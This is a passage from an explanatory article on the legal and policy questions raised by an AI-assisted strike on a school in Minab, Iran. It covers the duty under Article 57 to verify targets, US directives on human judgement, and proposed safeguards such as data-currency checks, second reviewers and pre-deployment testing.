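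A live view was not essential, however, because the building had been a school for years, and someone who looked at it carefully a week earlier would have learned almost as much about its use as on the day. Bryant, who had called in thousands of strikes as a ground controller, told The Intercept that an image and a report of an enemy location are "just the start". He said targeting staff should then check them against other intelligence and examine the target, and any civilians there, in as near real time as possible.

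A fail-safe rule for fixed targets could require the same thing. Nobody could launch a missile until an analyst had looked at a recent image and at least one source from outside the target file, and had confirmed in writing what the building was now used for. Without that confirmation, the building would drop off the list. This rule would have protected the school even with the analyst's note lost in its separate tool, because someone would have had to show that the building was military before it could be attacked. The checks that Central Command seems to have used protected the school only if someone showed that it was not a military building.

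Applying the rule would take time, but perhaps less than its opponents would fear. If each confirmation took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or ten hours each from 50 analysts. The Israeli military says the two countries spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists. Planners would have to drop some lawful targets for lack of a clear image. A surprise attack is also most effective in its first hours, when boats, missiles and officers are still where planners expect them, but the buildings of a naval base would still have been there the next day.

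An analyst could also misread a recent picture, particularly if the school had no playground. And commanders would have to follow the rule. The limit on the age of intelligence was meant to work similarly, but CNN's sources say senior officers set its warnings aside when they needed targets quickly.

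## The legal duty to verify a target and cancel an attack

Whether the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab broke the law depends largely on how much checking it required of them. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires attackers to check a target beforehand and, separately, to stop an attack that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't mention observers or controllers.

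### Article 57 and the states it binds

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to make sure that the target is military and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians.

Another clause requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Throughout, they must take constant care to spare civilians.

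The duty to verify resembles a fail-safe check, because before an attack someone must establish, as far as is feasible, that the target is military. The duty to cancel is a veto check that applies only if someone learns something new.

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty bound none of the three main parties to the 2026 war. Customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, applies to all three. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, treats the duty to cancel the same way.

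The main rules in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* on this duty require combatants to take feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks, and to "assess in good faith the information that is available to them". *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a Lieber Institute analysis of AI-assisted artillery by Captain Megan Ezekannagha of the Texas Army National Guard, quotes these rules.

The words "good faith" matter when attackers are mistaken. As Just Security explains, the international rule against attacking civilian buildings is objective, so an attack on a school breaks it whatever the attackers believed. The US holds that a reasonable belief, held in good faith, is enough. Even under the US rule, officers who made little effort to check would struggle to show that their belief was reasonable.

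### What is feasible, and what to do in doubt

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites this definition from a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps. For example, whether a pilot has to circle for another look may depend on how much fuel is left and whether the aircraft is under fire.

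The US manual gives examples of precautions for verifying a target:

- Review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is.
- Check the location against no-strike lists.
- Re-examine approved targets at reasonable intervals, for instance to see whether the enemy still uses them.
- Gather more information, for instance by identifying the target visually with a drone.
- Confirm during a planned attack that the object is the intended target.

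The last of these would not have saved the school, because the school building was the intended target. Checking again who used the building would have been much more likely to save it.

The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not serving a military purpose. Until July 2023, the US manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption. It now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

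This presumption is weaker when the file is wrong. An attacker who suspects soldiers are inside a building listed as a school has to give it the benefit of the doubt, but if the file wrongly lists the school as a naval base, the attacker may see no doubt to resolve. The presumption protects a misclassified building only if attackers also have to look for evidence that might create doubt.

### When nobody is watching

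Article 57 specifies who must verify a target, but not to whom a mistake must become apparent. The answer is usually easy when an observer is present. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan saw survivors in women's clothes and stopped firing. But a ship's crew that has launched a cruise missile at coordinates doesn't see the target.

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel an attack applies only to the people controlling it, which would reward a military for keeping them ignorant. On a broad reading, the duty applies if anyone in the armed forces knows of a reason to cancel, which would include the analyst who recorded the Minab school in 2019. The Red Cross's wording of the customary rule requires each party to the conflict to do everything feasible to cancel. This supports something closer to the broad reading, since a government can arrange for warnings to reach the people who are firing, although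 officers can't act on a note they have no way of knowing about.

During the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, for example, Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned an American officer. The mistake was then apparent to someone on the American side, or should have been, but the gunship's crew did not hear of it and kept firing.

Once the first missile in an attack hits, there may be no time to stop the others. Just Security says that launching or programming the later missiles at Minab would raise a serious concern about constant care if nobody had reassessed the target after the first hit. In its account, the principal had time between the first two explosions to move pupils and telephone parents. But the father who was waiting at the door reported hearing all three within about ten seconds. At a Tomahawk's speed of about 250 metres a second, a missile ten seconds behind the first would have been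 only 2.5 kilometres away when the first hit. If he is right, nobody could realistically have reacted to the first explosion in time to stop the rest.

A military that removes its observers therefore has to rely much more on verification before launch. Observers supplied current information about the target. An attacker who chooses a method without one must still verify the target, and must get that information another way if feasible. Just Security argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data, and that using years-old data on a fixed site is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible when anyone could check the site with commercial satellite images.

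New technology can also make more checking feasible, and *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that this can raise the standard a military has to meet. The paper cites a Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. With checks that fast, a commander would find it harder to claim there was no time for them. The paper also points out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate.

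The main objection is that the law requires a result and leaves the method to the attacker. Ezekannagha writes that the law does not require any specific technology. It does not require a human spotter either. The manual lists visual identification as one possible precaution, and armies have long fired lawfully at targets that nobody could see.

She writes about counter-battery fire, which the US Army calls counterfire. An enemy gun is always a lawful target, but it may move within minutes. She argues that the law tolerates fewer precautions when time is this short, provided that commanders act in good faith. She also asks whether an officer who ignores a system designed to reduce uncertainty has really assessed the available information. She thinks commanders must learn how such systems work and build them into their procedures, but don't have to accept every recommendation.

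Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses to decide faster cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. This conflicts less with Ezekannagha's argument than it may seem, because the enemy's fire creates the hurry in her main example, and she too expects more checking when a target is deliberate. A surprise assault on a date the attackers have chosen is a harder case. Human Rights Watch would count the deadline as self-imposed, but a commander could reply that the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations such as surprise. That reply would justify haste only for targets that might move or fight back if the attack came later, and a building on the edge of a naval base does not fit that description well.

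### Legal views of the Minab strike

Just Security considers the strike a breach of the rule against attacking civilian buildings, and a failure to verify the target a separate breach. But it says a war crimes prosecution would probably fail, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Even gross negligence does not meet that standard, and early reports suggested that nobody approving the strike knew the building was a school. The United States isn't a party to the statute, although many of its allies are.

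The analysis suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law instead. Prosecutors would have to show that someone knew or should have known of a duty and negligently failed to perform it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst or a contractor.

Marta Bo, a researcher at an international law institute in The Hague, is more inclined to see a crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people choosing the target had at least consciously accepted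 the risk of hitting civilians.

Bo treats recklessness as sufficient for some targeting crimes, while Just Security doubts that the Rome Statute allows this. The two analyses also disagree about what a bad mistake reveals. Staff who trust a database may be careless without ever thinking that a school might be there, so Bo's inference works better for someone who saw a warning and dismissed it.

Both analyses predate CNN's report that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. That report strengthens the case that some commanders knowingly took a risk. But according to Just Security, commanders could be liable for subordinates' crimes only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information clearly pointing to them, and a general warning about old files may be too vague to meet that standard.

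Bo also argues that failing to set up an AI system to use recent data would breach the duty to take precautions. She assumes that such systems can flag old data, which Maven apparently could not do until after the strike. Her argument is therefore stronger against commanders who ignored the warnings in the databases than against whoever configured Maven.

### What US policy means by human judgement

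The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website.

The word "appropriate" in the US directive has no fixed meaning. The US government has told other states that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that such judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander might exercise it by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. In September 2025, 42 states called instead for "meaningful human control", a phrase the directive does not use.

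The directive governs weapons and does not clearly cover separate software that only recommends targets to a person. Such software must still comply with the law of war and ordinary targeting rules. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including software for planning and developing targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

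The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. It does not appear to have published a revision in 2026. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to tell Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

The Senate's version of the next defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, goes further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that commanders must have "ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the situation and being able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force.

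An ability to intervene is only a veto check. The bill would also train staff to question the software and would keep a record of its failures. Just Security notes that none of the proposals specifies how much time or information a person needs for a real review, or addresses the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. The House and Senate must agree on one text before any of this becomes law, and that text usually comes to a vote in December or January.

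### A pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes that when there is credible evidence that a system was involved in grave civilian harm, its use in comparable missions must be suspended and the data and approvals independently reviewed. The government would also have to explain the system's role in public. He takes the idea of a compulsory pause from software companies, some of which stop new releases when a service has failed too often.

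This would restore something like the artillery command "check firing", after which a battery has to find the problem before it resumes firing. It could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have protected people near other old targets in the following weeks of the campaign.

Commanders could object that a false report of civilian deaths might deprive them of a useful system during a battle. A rule would have to specify who decides whether the evidence is credible, and how quickly they must decide. Suspending Maven would also leave the danger in place if the fault lay in a database and staff kept using the same files to carry out attacks by older methods.

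Human Rights Watch proposes a broader halt that would not wait for a particular disaster. Its briefing for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly had called to discuss military AI, proposes that states immediately stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they can meet several conditions. These include reliable data, systems whose outputs people can explain and trace, and a pace that users can follow.

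Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, made the opposite case to the House Armed Services Committee in May. He testified that Maven's engineers had studied how people make decisions and built tools that "amplify human judgment", and that the war with Iran was validating this approach. His evidence includes a fourfold rise in users and faster coordination of targeting. Those figures show heavy use of the system but don't measure how often it led staff to a wrong target. A moratorium could also leave civilians less protected if it stopped staff from using software that finds schools or people near a target, although its wording might allow tools that only give warnings.

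### Proof that the data are current

Ezekannagha recommends that units check on a fixed schedule whether their target databases and other inputs are still accurate. A named person at each level would be responsible for updates, and staff would learn to recognise flawed inputs. Changes to no-strike lists and damage settings would need approval at a defined level.

Requiring proof that target data is current before a strike would restore part of what an observer provided, without anyone near the target. For fixed sites, this is probably the most direct way to address the failure at Minab. But commanders reportedly bypassed the existing warnings, so a new rule would add little unless strikes were blocked when the proof was missing, or a senior officer had to give written reasons for overriding the requirement.

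The case against strictly requiring a fresh look at the target is that cloud, jamming or air defences can prevent one, and some attacks cannot wait. A rule could exempt urgent attacks on moving targets. It would also have to require proof of a building's current use, not just a recent photograph.

### A second reviewer

The Cove suggests requiring a second person to approve some AI-recommended strikes. Units would set the threshold for this review, for example by expected civilian harm, as well as the reviewer's rank and the maximum delay. A lawyer would also use evidence independent of the AI to check whether the target is lawful. In Congress, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require additional human review of uncertain or unusual outputs.

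This would restore the separation between the controller who identified a target and the pilot who attacked it, but it would take time. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical commander with 90 seconds to decide. In that time, a second reviewer could do little more than read the same screen.

The threshold is also a problem because neither trigger would necessarily have sent the Minab school to a second reviewer. Staff who believed the building was military would probably have predicted few civilian casualties, and the software would not have marked the wrong label as uncertain. Reviewing a random sample of apparently safe targets would be more likely to find such errors, particularly if the reviewers had to use sources outside the file.

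### Testing before use

Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that a targeting system can operate within the law. They want tests to cover the whole arrangement, including the data, the display, the staff and how much time the staff have, because a model that does well alone may perform badly when tired people have to process thousands of its outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.

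Observers saw some failures as they happened, although they were not a form of testing. Good tests could replace part of that feedback and supply the error rates that are missing from the public record. The tests would have to include target files with outdated descriptions, like the one for the Minab school.

A standard based on error rates can still allow the number of mistakes to rise. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. Suppose the same standard applied to targeting software, and both people and software got 2% of targets wrong. If staff could process 1,000 targets without the software and 5,000 with it, mistakes would rise from 20 to 100.

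Human Rights Watch acknowledges that testing can only partly show how AI will behave. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He worries that the restrictions won't loosen quickly enough as the tools improve. A long approval process could leave staff using an older, less accurate model. But when a model is updated often, earlier test results may reveal little about how the current version behaves.

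The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, held a further hearing on this debate on September 16, 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission asked them to discuss gaps in the rules and what policymakers could do about them. It can publicise these proposals but cannot write them into law.
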